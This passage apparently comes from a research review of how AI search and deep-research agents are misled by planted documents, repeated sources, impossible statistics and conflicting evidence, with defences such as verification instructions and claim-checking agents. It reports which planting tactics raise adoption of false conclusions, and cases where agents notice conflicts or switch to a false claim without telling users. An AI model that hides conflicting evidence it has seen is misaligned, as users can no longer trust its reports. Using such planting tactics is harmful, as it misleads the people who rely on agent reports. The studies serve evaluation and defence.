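Zhu and colleagues tested two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. Without the planted documents, no report adopted a false conclusion. With one planted document, an average of 54.7% did. Adding more documents raised the average only slightly, to a peak of 61% with three. The number of documents mattered more for Google's Gemini Deep Research, where the rate rose from 27% with one to 54% with three.

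The timing of the documents had the largest effect on the open-source systems. The adoption rate was 40.5% when the documents appeared in the first search and 44.2% when they appeared in later ones. It rose to 85.5% when they arrived with the last search results, just before the system wrote its report. A system that receives a false claim this late has no searches left to find evidence against it. The most recent text may also have more influence on what a model writes, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

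The apparent source also affected adoption. Documents that looked like scientific papers led to adoption in 61% of reports, compared with 37.5% for social media posts. Attributing a document to a prestigious institution instead of an obscure one raised the rate from 46% to 61%. The gap was much wider for Gemini Deep Research, at 54% for prestigious institutions and 8% for obscure ones.

Two systems can adopt false conclusions at similar rates even if one retrieves planted documents less often and the other is misled by them less often. WebThinker with Intern-S1-Pro retrieved a planted document in 72% of tasks and adopted the false conclusion in 76% of those, for an overall rate of 55%. With Qwen3.5-397B, it retrieved one in 98% of tasks but adopted the conclusion in only 51% of those, for an overall rate of 50%. These figures don't record whether the system also retrieved a page that contradicted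 the false conclusion, so it is unclear whether it failed to find such evidence or found it and didn't use it.

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow, which had adoption rates of 60 to 76% without them. In the first, they instructed DeerFlow before it began its research to treat every claim as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it, which lowered the rates to between 37 and 57%. In the second, another agent checked the finished report claim by claim, which lowered them to between 20 and 58%.

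Using both defences worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, and one of these models had a rate of 15%. For Intern-S1-Pro, the rate with both defences was 62%, worse than with either alone. This may be because the checking agent searched the same collection of pages, so it could find the planted documents again and treat them as confirmation.

The models could recognise the planted documents when asked about them directly. Before the experiment, the researchers had five models with search tools check each document, and kept only the documents that all five classified as misleading. The five included all three models used in DeerFlow and WebThinker. The same models accepted many of the false conclusions when the documents appeared during a longer task.

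### Whether search rank matters

Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents rely too heavily on the top search result, but Zhu and colleagues found that rank made almost no difference. The adoption rate was 66.2% when the planted documents were at the front of the results and 64.5% when they were at the back.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Shah and Ozgur tested only the top position. Their experiment measures the combined effect of adding a false article and placing it first. The same article might have had as large an effect in tenth place. Shah and Ozgur present reliance on rank as a hypothesis.

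Xiao and Yu varied only the order of the documents. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the correct answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Placing the wrong document ahead of the correct one made nine of the ten models give the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points. The increase was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, had too many missing responses to draw a conclusion. When the models instead received the full text of all the evidence at the start, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

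Rank may matter most when an agent reads only a few pages. Xiao and Yu allowed three tool calls in this test, enough for one search and two documents. When the wrong document was ranked first, Claude Opus 5 did not open the correct one in 142 of 200 runs, and it gave the wrong answer in 43% of those 142 runs. It never gave the wrong answer in the 58 runs in which it opened the correct document. The systems that Zhu and colleagues tested searched repeatedly, with ten results per search by default, so a document near the end of a list could still be used in the report. In their test of timing, the adoption rate was highest for the documents that arrived last, even though these were also at the bottom of the list.

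The competing evidence also differed. In the Synthetic Web, several true articles always contradicted the false one, so the false article's position could affect which articles an agent read. Some of the false conclusions in the study by Zhu and colleagues concerned things that do not exist, such as an invented software feature. Few real pages would mention such a feature, and fewer would deny that it exists, so a planted document faced less competing evidence wherever it appeared.

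These differences do not explain every wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the correct document in 193 of the 200 runs in which the wrong one came first, but still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those. With one document supporting each answer, it had little basis for a choice and may have chosen based on the order. It would have been more defensible to decline to choose, as several other models did in most runs.

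Moving the false article down the list in the Synthetic Web would be the most direct way to settle the question, but Shah and Ozgur leave that to future work. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) varied the position of three misleading pages for one model, Gemini-3-Flash, and found no significant effect. But in one version of the test, the model endorsed the misleading content in 77% of cases with the pages at the top and 64% with them in the middle, so a moderate effect remains possible.

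A search agent may never look past the first page of results. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents in online stores designed to steer their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 attempts at the hardest tasks. Each time, it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the requirements, although the best one was on a later page. The agents tested often said they had searched enough, whether or not they had found the best product.

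### Getting agents to keep searching

Instructions to check the evidence help more when they are specific. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify the answer raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false summary from 12% to 28%, while an instruction to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 67%. However, the second instruction identifies the kind of page that misleads the agent, which a user would rarely know in advance.

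Xiao and Yu told agents to search for evidence against their leading answer. When the user had suggested a wrong answer, this instruction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 40 points, almost making up for the accuracy lost to the suggestion. GLM-5 gained 30 points while opening hardly any more of the documents that supported the correct answer, so the instruction seems to have helped it better use evidence it was already finding. MiniMax M2.5 opened those documents more often but became 10.5 points less accurate.

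In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), agents tended to settle on the first explanation that looked defensible and write their report after one shallow pass. The researchers added an external program that could reject an agent's attempt to finish and require more work. In one run, the agent continued but reached the same answer, which suggests that the extra work did not push it into inventing a new result.

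*Explore Before Committing* (2026) proposes an earlier intervention, in which the agent pursues several hypotheses in separate searches before settling on one. This should help most when the agent is looking in the wrong place. The paper reports that failures on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, mostly begin with errors early in the search. On two other tests, FRAMES and GAIA, failures come more often from mistakes in using tools or combining evidence, which a wider search would do less to fix.

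An agent can also search for too long. In one run, *KARL* (2026), a search agent trained by trial and error, found the correct answer at step 7 and then made more than ten further searches. In other runs, it answered on partial evidence. A fixed minimum number of searches would waste effort on some questions and still be too low for others.

The system in *Don't Stop Early* (2026) instead sets conditions before each research step, and the agent gathers evidence until it meets them. For the garden shed, one condition might be that the agent has found the current text of the ordinance, including any amendments. An agent that had read only the original ordinance and the leaflet would have to keep searching. This works only if the conditions cover whatever could change the answer. If none of them required checking for amendments, the agent could still stop too early.

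## Invented statistics accepted when several sources agree

An agent that reads many sources can still be misled if they agree for the wrong reason. In the garden shed example, the agent counted four confirmations of a rule that had changed. How strongly agreement supports a claim depends on where each source got its information.

### Why copies add nothing

Suppose three sources answer the same yes-or-no question. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are *independent*, meaning that one source's mistake does not make another's more likely. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

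If the second and third sources copied the first, all three are right or wrong together, so the majority is right only 80% of the time. Even a single copy removes the benefit of consulting three sources, because the original and its copy always form a majority.

The gap is wider when all three sources agree. If both answers were equally likely at first and three independent sources agree, their answer is 98.5% likely to be right (0.512 ÷ 0.520). If the sources are copies, their answer is still 80% likely to be right. A reader who mistakes the copies for independent sources will be overconfident by 18.5 percentage points.

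*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) measured this effect with 16 reports that all derived from one piece of evidence. When a method pooled the reports as if they were independent, its ranges contained the true value only 40% of the time, compared with 86% for a method that accounted for their common origin.

Different web pages often take their information from the same source. Twenty news sites may carry the same agency report, and two medical articles may analyse the same patients. Pages can be independent on one point but not on another. Two reviews of a phone may both quote the maker's figure for battery life but test the camera separately.

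### Repetition counted as confirmation

Language models often give weight to repetition itself. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents that argued for one side or the other. Each model first answered from memory. Naphade then showed the model up to ten documents that opposed its answer. In one condition the documents came from different pages, and in the other they were rewordings of a single page.

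| Model | Changed its answer after different documents | Changed its answer after rewordings of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

With only one or two documents, Llama changed its answer more often when they came from different pages, but as the number grew, rewordings changed it more often. When the models began with one document for each side, Llama responded more to new documents than to rewordings, though smaller models sometimes still responded more to rewordings. The documents carried no web address or date, so the models had only the text to indicate whether two of them shared an origin.

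An experiment in *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) separates the effect of repetition from that of a true majority. Thirteen open-weight models read conflicting facts about fictional people and places, one version from a government agency and the other from a social media user. The models generally preferred the government's version. When the researchers showed the same user's version twice, every model switched to it. When they instead named two users above a single copy of the text, the models still preferred the government's version. The models evidently responded to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources.

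Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually did not fully restore the original preference. Additional training worked better. For one small model, it reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% when combined with an instruction to consider credibility. The models all date from 2025 or earlier and had to choose an answer immediately, without reasoning.

The way a harness divides text can change how much that text influences a model. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models the same 160 words from one document, either as a single record or as four. Splitting the text raised the probability the models gave to the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Many search tools cut long pages into pieces, so one page could gain influence this way even if nobody copied it.

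According to *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), adding different kinds of documents improved small models' accuracy clearly more than adding duplicates or rewordings did. This does not contradict Naphade, who measured how often documents changed a model's answer, not whether the new answer was correct.

A newer model made the same mistake even though it could recognise a shared origin. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.5 identified two medical reports as coming from the same clinical trial in all ten attempts. In five separate attempts at weighing the evidence, it counted the second report as independent support every time. It stopped making the error when the researchers told it how the reports were related or gave it a general rule about reports from the same study, but neither remedy worked for a Qwen model. The numbers are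 small, but the deep research systems similarly accepted planted documents that their models could recognise when asked directly.

### Statistics that could not be true

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap with invented statistics. The models in their experiment received the figures from a source, rather than making them up, and had to decide how far to trust them.

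Each trial showed a model a workplace chat in which a senior colleague, an outside institution, an in-house analyst and a third party gave different estimates of the same number. The model then gave its own estimate. The three scenarios covered a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

The experiment used a *factorial design*, which tests every combination of several factors. The analyst's message came in six versions:

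- a bare estimate;
- an estimate with a suitable method;
- an estimate with a suitable method and valid statistics;
- an estimate with a suitable method and impossible statistics;
- an estimate with technical jargon that did not fit the task;
- an estimate with the same jargon and supporting statistics.

The researchers crossed these six versions with 24 patterns of agreement among the sources, eight patterns of disclosed conflicts of interest and two ways of presenting the senior colleague. This gave 2,304 conditions per scenario, and they ran each condition 20 times. The study covers more than a million trials.

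In the retention scenario, the analyst might report, based on 2,400 accounts, that a company keeps 75% of its customers, while the other three sources say 45%, 48% and 45%. The valid version of his message gives a 95% confidence interval, a range showing the uncertainty in an estimate, of 72 to 78%, and the impossible version gives 74.97 to 75.03%. For 2,400 accounts, a simple calculation gives a margin of about 1.7 percentage points either way, so the impossible version's interval is more than 50 times too narrow.

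The flaws in the other scenarios were harder to see. The advertising study divided 14 regions into two groups of seven, which can be done in 3,432 ways. Its statistical test therefore could not produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst reported 0.00003. In the disease scenario, he reported a correlation of 0.97 between measurements that are too noisy to correlate so strongly.

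Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence as

*w* = (*y* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

where *y* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's and *c* is the average of the other sources that took a position. A weight of 0 means the model followed the others, and 1 means it followed the analyst. In the retention example, *a* is 75 and *c* is 46, so an estimate of 65% gives a weight of about 0.66. The weight measures trust, not accuracy, because the companies and diseases are fictional.

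The table shows the weights when the analyst disagreed with everyone else. The last three columns show how often each model identified the actual flaw in a separate test, where it reviewed the analyst's impossible claim on its own.

| Model | Weight with valid statistics | Weight with impossible statistics | Flaw found: retention | Flaw found: advertising | Flaw found: disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
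| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 100% | 15% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 100% | 7% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 100% | 0% | 84% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 95% | 1% | 93% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 97% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 100% | 23% | 20% |

When shown the retention claim alone, the models could usually find its flaw, but they rarely found the one in the advertising claim. The review prompt also led all six to criticise every valid claim, so the test shows only that they could name a flaw when asked to look for one, not that they could tell good statistics from bad.

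Much of the analyst's influence came from the description of his method, which was the same in the valid and impossible versions, and that influence was reasonable. The error was the extra weight the models gave to impossible statistics, which added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. They should have added none, and arguably should have cast doubt on the analyst's work. Jargon that did not fit the task gained him little in most cases, so not all technical language swayed the models.

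Some models did trust a source less when its statistics had the most obvious flaw, impossible figures. When Pradhan and Goley asked which source was most credible in the retention scenario, Opus 4.5 chose the analyst in 98% of trials when his statistics were valid and 52% when they were impossible. In the other two scenarios, it chose him every time, even when his figures were impossible. So it is too strong to say that Opus treats invented statistics as valid in the easiest case.

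Models sometimes noticed the problem and relied on the analyst anyway. In the retention scenario, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the impossible interval in 12 to 29% of trials, but still endorsed the analyst in about half to three quarters of those trials. Sonnet 4.5 called one interval "suspicious" but decided to give the analyst's work "significant weight". A model judge labelled the reasoning. A human checked 100 samples and agreed with the judge in 81 of them about whether the model had raised a question.

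Telling the models to think critically made almost no difference. A checklist naming the kinds of error to look for had more effect, but it also lowered some models' trust in valid statistics, which Pradhan and Goley call blanket scepticism. Their figures also suggest some improvement in judgment. With the checklist, Opus 4.5 gave impossible statistics a weight of 0.28 and valid ones 0.50, whereas it had weighted them nearly equally before. However, the user would have to know what to look for, as with the most effective instruction in *DRNOISE*.

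Agreement did not cause the models to accept the invented statistics. The analyst's presentation mattered most when he was the only dissenter. When most of the others shared his position, the models' estimates followed the majority, and it made little difference whether his statistics were valid, impossible or missing. The researchers do not treat this smaller effect as proof that presentation matters less, because *a* and *c* are closer together in that case, which makes the measure less sensitive. In both cases, the models did not use the evidence that the figures were impossible.

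### Looking inside the models

Pradhan and Goley also examined two open models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think, to find out what happened to that evidence. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns every piece of text into a long list of numbers called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a weighted sum of these numbers.

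The researchers built their probe by averaging the model's activations separately for messages with valid statistics and messages with impossible ones. They then scored new messages by their position along the direction between the two averages. They trained the probe on one scenario and tested it on another, so it could not succeed by memorising the wording of a single example. The results below are from the eighth of 64 layers, before the model began to answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

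| Model | Valid or impossible statistics, analyst alone | Valid or impossible statistics, four sources | Suitable or unsuitable method, four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

The probe could separate valid from impossible statistics when the analyst's message appeared alone. When there were four sources to combine, it performed at about chance, though a probe for whether the method was suitable still worked. A probe that could detect more complicated patterns did no better on the statistics.

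A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. For that, the researchers used *causal tracing*:

1. They ran the model on a chat and recorded its activations and its estimate.
2. They ran it again with random noise added to the analyst's description of his method and statistics, which changed the estimate.
3. They restored the original activations at one layer and one part of the text at a time, and measured how far the estimate returned to its original value.

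If restoring certain activations brings the estimate back, those activations carry information that affects it. In Qwen's earlier layers, the main effect came from the analyst's description, and in the later layers it came from the position where the model writes its answer. The pattern was almost the same for valid and impossible statistics. The effect was large when the analyst stood alone and close to zero when the majority agreed with him. A partial test on OLMo gave broadly similar results.

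These experiments suggest that the description of the method influenced the estimate and that nothing corrected for the impossible numbers. They do not show that the models understood the flaw and then forgot it, because probes can pick up features that only correlate with the one of interest. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that scored 0.985 and appeared to detect what a model believed. It may instead have detected the model's false answer and reversed it, and its score fell to chance in a test that ruled this out.

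The statistics probe may have relied on a similar shortcut. It separated valid from impossible advertising statistics very well, although the models almost never identified the impossible ones. The retention and advertising claims both contained unusually long decimals, which a probe could detect without any information about whether the figures were possible. In the disease scenario, the probe's predictions were often reversed, and the researchers counted a reliably reversed prediction as a success. The models may therefore have represented several surface features rather than a general notion of an impossible statistic.

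The drop to chance shows only that the models lost a signal that carried over from one scenario to another. A probe trained and tested only on the retention scenario still scored 0.995 in OLMo, so some trace of the impossible interval survived. In the causal tracing, the models had to answer at once, so the results do not explain what happens when they reason at length. Tests on two open models also cannot establish what happens inside Claude or GPT-5.4, even though those models' answers show a similar pattern.

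### When following the majority is reasonable

Deferring to the majority is often a good policy. An agent can rarely repeat a clinical trial or audit a company's accounts, and if its sources are independent and usually right, the majority will be right more often than any one of them. In the experiment by Pradhan and Goley, a model that followed the other three sources would not have accepted the lone analyst's invented statistics. Even a repeated claim can deserve some extra trust, because a newspaper that checks an agency report before printing it adds evidence, although less than a separate investigation would.

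The policy fails when the sources share an origin, as with the leaflet and the blogs. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that agreement among agents has the same weakness if they share a model, a search tool or a collection of documents.

Trusting the majority also fails when most sources are wrong, even if they are independent. If three independent sources are each right only 40% of the time, perhaps because of a popular misconception, the majority is right 35% of the time. Adding more sources of the same kind makes the majority even less reliable.

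A majority of sources should not outweigh decisive evidence. The amendment to the shed ordinance is one document against four, but it sets the current rule. Likewise, an impossible confidence interval remains impossible however many sources support the estimate reported with it.

An agent can avoid some of these errors by grouping pages by origin before it counts them. The text alone isn't always enough to do this, because Liu, Zhou and Wang prove that the same wording can be consistent with different origins. Two pages may give the same figure because their writers copied it or because they measured it separately. If the agent can't find out which, it should report that the pages agree but that it couldn't establish whether they are independent.

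## Agents that notice conflicting evidence and do not report it

When sources disagree and an agent can't work out which one is right, the reader needs to know about the disagreement. In the garden shed example, one agent instead wrote that the limit was "between 100 and 120 square feet, depending on the shed". That answer hides both the conflict and its cause, a change in the city's rule.

An answer that merges conflicting evidence does not show whether the agent overlooked the conflict or saw it and left it out, but the agent's trajectory sometimes does. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a pilot test in which agents interpreted medical images and then received a false claim about them. One agent first wrote that both halves of a patient's diaphragm had their normal dome shape. After reading a false claim attributed to a radiologist,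 it reported that the dome shape was gone, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist", and did not mention its earlier reading. The researchers formed eleven groups, by model and condition, from the cases in which an agent adopted the false claim. A model judge found no mention of disagreement in ten of the groups, and found it in two of 13 cases in the eleventh.

### Identify, Solve and Escalate

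*Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents respond to conflicting evidence as they should, by recognising the conflict, following it up, and telling the user if doubt remains. The agents were given questions that involved a conflict and control questions that did not.

*Identify* measures whether the agent recognised conflicts where they existed and only there. A model judge reads everything the agent wrote before its final answer. It flags the run if the agent named a specific disagreement, admitted that its earlier belief was wrong, or named a fact that it needed and could not find. A remark such as "I should check this" does not count. *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that really involved a conflict, and *recall* is the share of conflict runs that the judge flagged. The score combines them:

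Identify F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that expressed doubt about everything would have low precision, and one that never expressed doubt would have low recall.

*Solve* measures whether the agent did anything after recognising the problem:

Solve = flagged runs with a follow-up / all flagged runs

A run has a follow-up if the agent made another tool call after noticing the conflict, never repeated a call exactly, and finished with an answer before it ran out of steps. The call does not have to concern the conflict, and the answer does not have to be right.

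*Escalate* covers only the conflict questions that the agent answered wrongly:

Escalate = wrong answers that report a specific doubt / all wrong answers

For this score, the judge reads only the final message. An answer passes if, for example, it gives two candidate figures and the source of each. "I don't know", "please verify" and a bare number all fail.

Suppose an agent attempts ten conflict questions and ten controls, and the judge flags six of the conflict runs and two of the controls. Precision is 75% (6/8) and recall is 60% (6/10), so Identify F1 is 67%. If the agent followed up in four of the eight flagged runs, Solve is 50%. Its ten answers to the conflict questions might look like this:

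| | Reports the conflict | Does not report it |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | 2 | 4 |
| **Wrong answer** | 1 | 3 |

Escalate is then 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. It excludes all six correct answers, even the four in which the agent settled a conflict without telling the user.

### Where the conflicts came from

Sun and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands with GPT-5 (listed as GPT-5.2 in one of the paper's tables), Qwen-Agent with two sizes of Qwen3.5, and ToolOrchestra with a small Nemotron model.

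In one part of the experiment, the researchers gave the agent a factual question and two passages that contradicted each other. The control used the same question with two passages that agreed. To ensure that the model had a stable belief, they used only questions it had answered the same way twice from memory, once in an open-ended format and once as multiple choice. No questions met this condition for Sonnet 4.6, so they left it out of this part.

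The other part used conflicts that could arise naturally during long tasks from GAIA, BrowseComp and MoNaCo, whose questions require evidence from many documents. The researchers chose questions where the model had answered wrongly from memory and stood by its answer when asked to check. The "natural conflict" is therefore between the model's belief and the correct answer. Web sources may all agree with each other, and the agent may never open a page that contradicts its belief. The controls were questions on which the model was right or had no firm belief.

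### What the agents did

Giving the agents conflicting evidence greatly reduced their accuracy. The four configurations tested answered 3 to 6.5% of the questions with conflicting evidence correctly, compared with 39 to 65% of the control questions.

The table shows two of the configurations on the natural conflicts.

| Configuration | Test | Accuracy | Identify F1 | Solve | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
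| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | BrowseComp | 55.2% | 90.0% | 37.9% | 0.0% |
| ToolOrchestra, Nemotron | BrowseComp | 8.3% | 32.2% | 59.3% | 41.0% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | MoNaCo | 8.3% | 33.7% | 37.8% | 13.9% |
| ToolOrchestra, Nemotron | MoNaCo | 30.2% | 37.8% | 8.0% | 38.8% |

Claude Code on BrowseComp is the clearest case of an agent that recognises a problem and does not report it. It answered 52 of its 116 conflict questions wrongly. An F1 of 90% requires a recall of at least 82%, so the judge must have flagged at least 95 of the 116 runs as ones where the agent recognised a problem. At least 31 of the wrong answers therefore came from flagged runs, but the agent did not report a problem in a form that Escalate accepts in any of the 52.

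Some of those failures may be less serious than they look, because the Identify measure counts a specific fact that the agent could not find, while the Escalate measure counts only a disagreement or an alternative answer. An agent could therefore notice that a fact was missing, tell the user, and still score zero on Escalate.

Sun and colleagues fitted a curve relating each measure to accuracy across all combinations of configuration and test. Between the lowest and highest accuracy, Escalate fell from about 38% to under 10%, and Solve fell from about 45% to under 10%. Identify showed no clear trend.

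Sun and colleagues also looked at when the competing answers first appeared. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, the correct answer most often came up in the first tenth of the steps. In runs that ended correctly, the model's original wrong belief also most often came up that early. They conclude that agents meet the conflict early and often fail to pursue it. But an agent can mention an answer without recognising a conflict. An agent that begins by listing possible answers may include the correct one before it has any evidence for it, and agents naturally state their first guess early.

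### Whether accurate agents report less

The link between accuracy and silence is weaker than the fitted curve suggests. On MoNaCo, Nemotron was more accurate than Claude Code and also reported doubt more often. GPT-5's accuracy there was 30.1%, almost the same as Nemotron's, but its Escalate score was 1.6%.

The curve also combines very different tests. The tests that supplied both conflicting passages in the question produced the lowest accuracy and some of the highest Escalate scores, up to 68%. Reporting a disagreement is easier when both passages are supplied, so part of the trend may come from the type of test.

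The definition of Escalate could also produce such a trend. In the invented example, suppose the agent improves and correctly answers the one question it had got wrong while reporting the conflict. Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%. Escalate falls from 25% to zero because the agent reported no conflict in its three remaining wrong answers, even though it is no less open with its users than before. An agent that is good at resolving the conflicts it notices will give wrong answers mainly where it noticed none. This effect cannot explain the result for Claude Code on BrowseComp, where many of the wrong answers came from flagged runs, but it could explain part of the general pattern.

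Comparisons between the natural conflicts and their controls also need care because the two sets contain different questions, whereas the supplied conflicts and their controls share the same ones. The smaller Qwen model answered 14% of its BrowseComp conflict questions correctly and 3% of the control questions. Conflicting evidence is unlikely to have made questions easier, so the control questions were probably harder to begin with.

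Sun and colleagues ran each model in only one harness, so their study also can't show whether the results are due to the model or the harness. Sonnet 4.6 might report more or fewer conflicts in OpenHands.

Grading error is a smaller concern. The judge matched the majority of three human annotators on 70% of 50 Identify samples and 72% of 50 Escalate samples, which the researchers had weighted towards difficult cases. The annotators agreed with each other on 76% and 85%, respectively. A gap of a few points between agents therefore means little, but grading error of this size would not account for the whole 41%.

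### Asking agents to report doubt

Sun and colleagues then added a paragraph to each agent's instructions, asking it to say which pieces of evidence conflicted and to state any remaining uncertainty in its final answer. The agent still had to give an answer. On MoNaCo, the added paragraph had a large effect on three of the four configurations below.

| Configuration | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Escalate before | Escalate after |
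|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 30.1% | 23.2% | 1.6% | 60.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 3.7% | 13.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen-Agent, Qwen3.5-9B | 26.9% | 25.9% | 16.7% | 44.9% |
| ToolOrchestra, Nemotron | 30.2% | 11.1% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

The agents could evidently report doubt when asked. With the new instruction, GPT-5 now reported a specific doubt in most of its wrong answers on MoNaCo, although its Identify F1 was only 3.7%. It may have noticed conflicts that its visible steps did not record, in which case Identify underestimates how many it noticed. The same instruction hardly affected Claude Code on BrowseComp, where Escalate rose from zero to 3.9%.

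A higher Escalate score is not always an improvement. The paper reports the score only for conflict questions, so it does not show how often agents began to report conflicts that did not exist. An agent that added an invented alternative to every answer would score 100%. With the instruction, Claude Code's Identify F1 on BrowseComp fell from 90.0% to 62.5%. More false alarms on the controls could have caused this drop, but the F1 score alone is not enough to confirm it.

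The loss in accuracy is also uncertain. GPT-5 lost 6.9 points on MoNaCo, but its original score had a margin of error of 4.8 points either way, and the researchers did not test whether the change was statistically significant. They suspect that the way developers train and score models is part of why agents don't report conflicting evidence.

### Conflicts that Escalate cannot count

Agents can also fail to report conflicting evidence when their answer is correct. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had passed an automatic correctness check. In 32 of them (12.5%), the assistant had retrieved conflicting evidence but did not acknowledge it.

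The true share may be higher, because grading stopped at an answer's first fault and 112 answers failed before the check for conflicts, mostly because their sources were not independent. Of the 144 answers that reached that check, 32 (22%) failed to report a conflict the assistant had seen. A user who asks a simple question may not need to hear about every disagreement, but one who later comes across the conflicting figure will not know that the assistant had already seen it.

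Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, use a task in which the agent should always report the conflict, so they don't need to restrict the study to wrong answers. They planted 73 numerical contradictions in collections of company documents and asked agents to write a report on anything a buyer should worry about. They tested three newer models: GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

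Agents working alone retrieved both conflicting figures in 50.2% of cases but reported the conflict in only 16.2%. Much of this gap may be due to agents not noticing the conflict, because a figure counts as retrieved even if it only appeared in a search extract.

Dividing the work among several agents brought in more evidence but did not improve the final report. In one version, a lead agent could not read the documents and relied on summaries from worker agents, each with its own share of the files. Together, the workers retrieved both conflicting figures in 68.7% of cases, but the final reports mentioned only 13.2% of the conflicts. When the workers had retrieved both figures, their summaries included both only 35% of the time. A worker that sees one revenue figure has no reason to treat it as important if the contradictory figure is in another worker's files.

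The system reported 34% of the conflicts when the same worker had read both figures, and 10% when different workers had read them. A single agent reported 22.5% of the first set and 18.9% of the second. The best result, 24.2%, came from letting the lead agent read documents itself and decide whether to use workers. Each model made only two attempts per task, and all the conflicts were numerical, so results may differ for other kinds of disagreement.

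### What a good answer does with each kind of conflict

An agent that reported every disagreement the same way would still serve its readers badly. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) sorts search results into five kinds, according to whether and why they disagree. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kinds to decide how a model should respond. The examples below apply the five kinds to the garden shed, with some sources added.

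| Relation between the sources | Example | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| No real conflict | One page gives the limit as 120 square feet and another as about 11 square metres. | Gives the answer. |
| Complementary information | One page gives the size limit and another the height limit. | Combines them. |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | Two lawyers disagree about whether a porch counts towards the floor area. | Sets out both views and says who holds each. |
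| Outdated information | The leaflet gives the old limit and the amendment gives the new one. | Gives the current rule and mentions the change. |
| Misinformation | A blog gives the limit as 210 square feet. | Gives the correct limit and, where useful, warns of the error. |

Combining sources into one statement is right when their information is complementary. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) gives the example of whether public transport is faster than driving in cities. Different cities may have different correct answers, so "it depends" is a fair summary. The merged answer about the shed is worded in the same way, "depending on the shed", but there one rule has replaced another, and no feature of the shed makes the limit 110 square feet.

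One question can involve several kinds of conflict. The amendment makes the leaflet out of date for some sheds but not for others, so to answer well, the agent should also ask when the homeowner ordered the shed.

Sometimes the documents support no answer, and the model should decline. Mishra and colleagues warn against declining whenever sources disagree, because a carefully limited answer is often possible. They tested four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on 736 questions, 128 of which had no answer in the supplied documents. Before training, the models' F1 score for declining at the right time was at most 0.43. After they were trained to judge each document and name the kind of conflict before answering, every model scored at least 0.83. With the shortest prompt, models trained on the answers alone did worse on every measure than models trained on these steps. The models tested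 date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may start from a higher score.

### Choosing a winner or reporting both sides

A retrieved page can also conflict with what the model learned in training. In May 2024, a search engine advised people to add glue to pizza sauce because of a joke in a forum thread. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) uses this example to argue that an answer can follow its source but leave out more accurate information the model learned in training.

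Many systems settle such conflicts with a fixed rule, such as always trusting the page or always trusting the model's memory. Pham and Tran score a correct answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and a refusal to answer as 0. If a share *π* of the pages is right, the average score of a fixed rule is

*S*(*π*) = *π* × *S*₁ + (1 − *π*) × *S*₀

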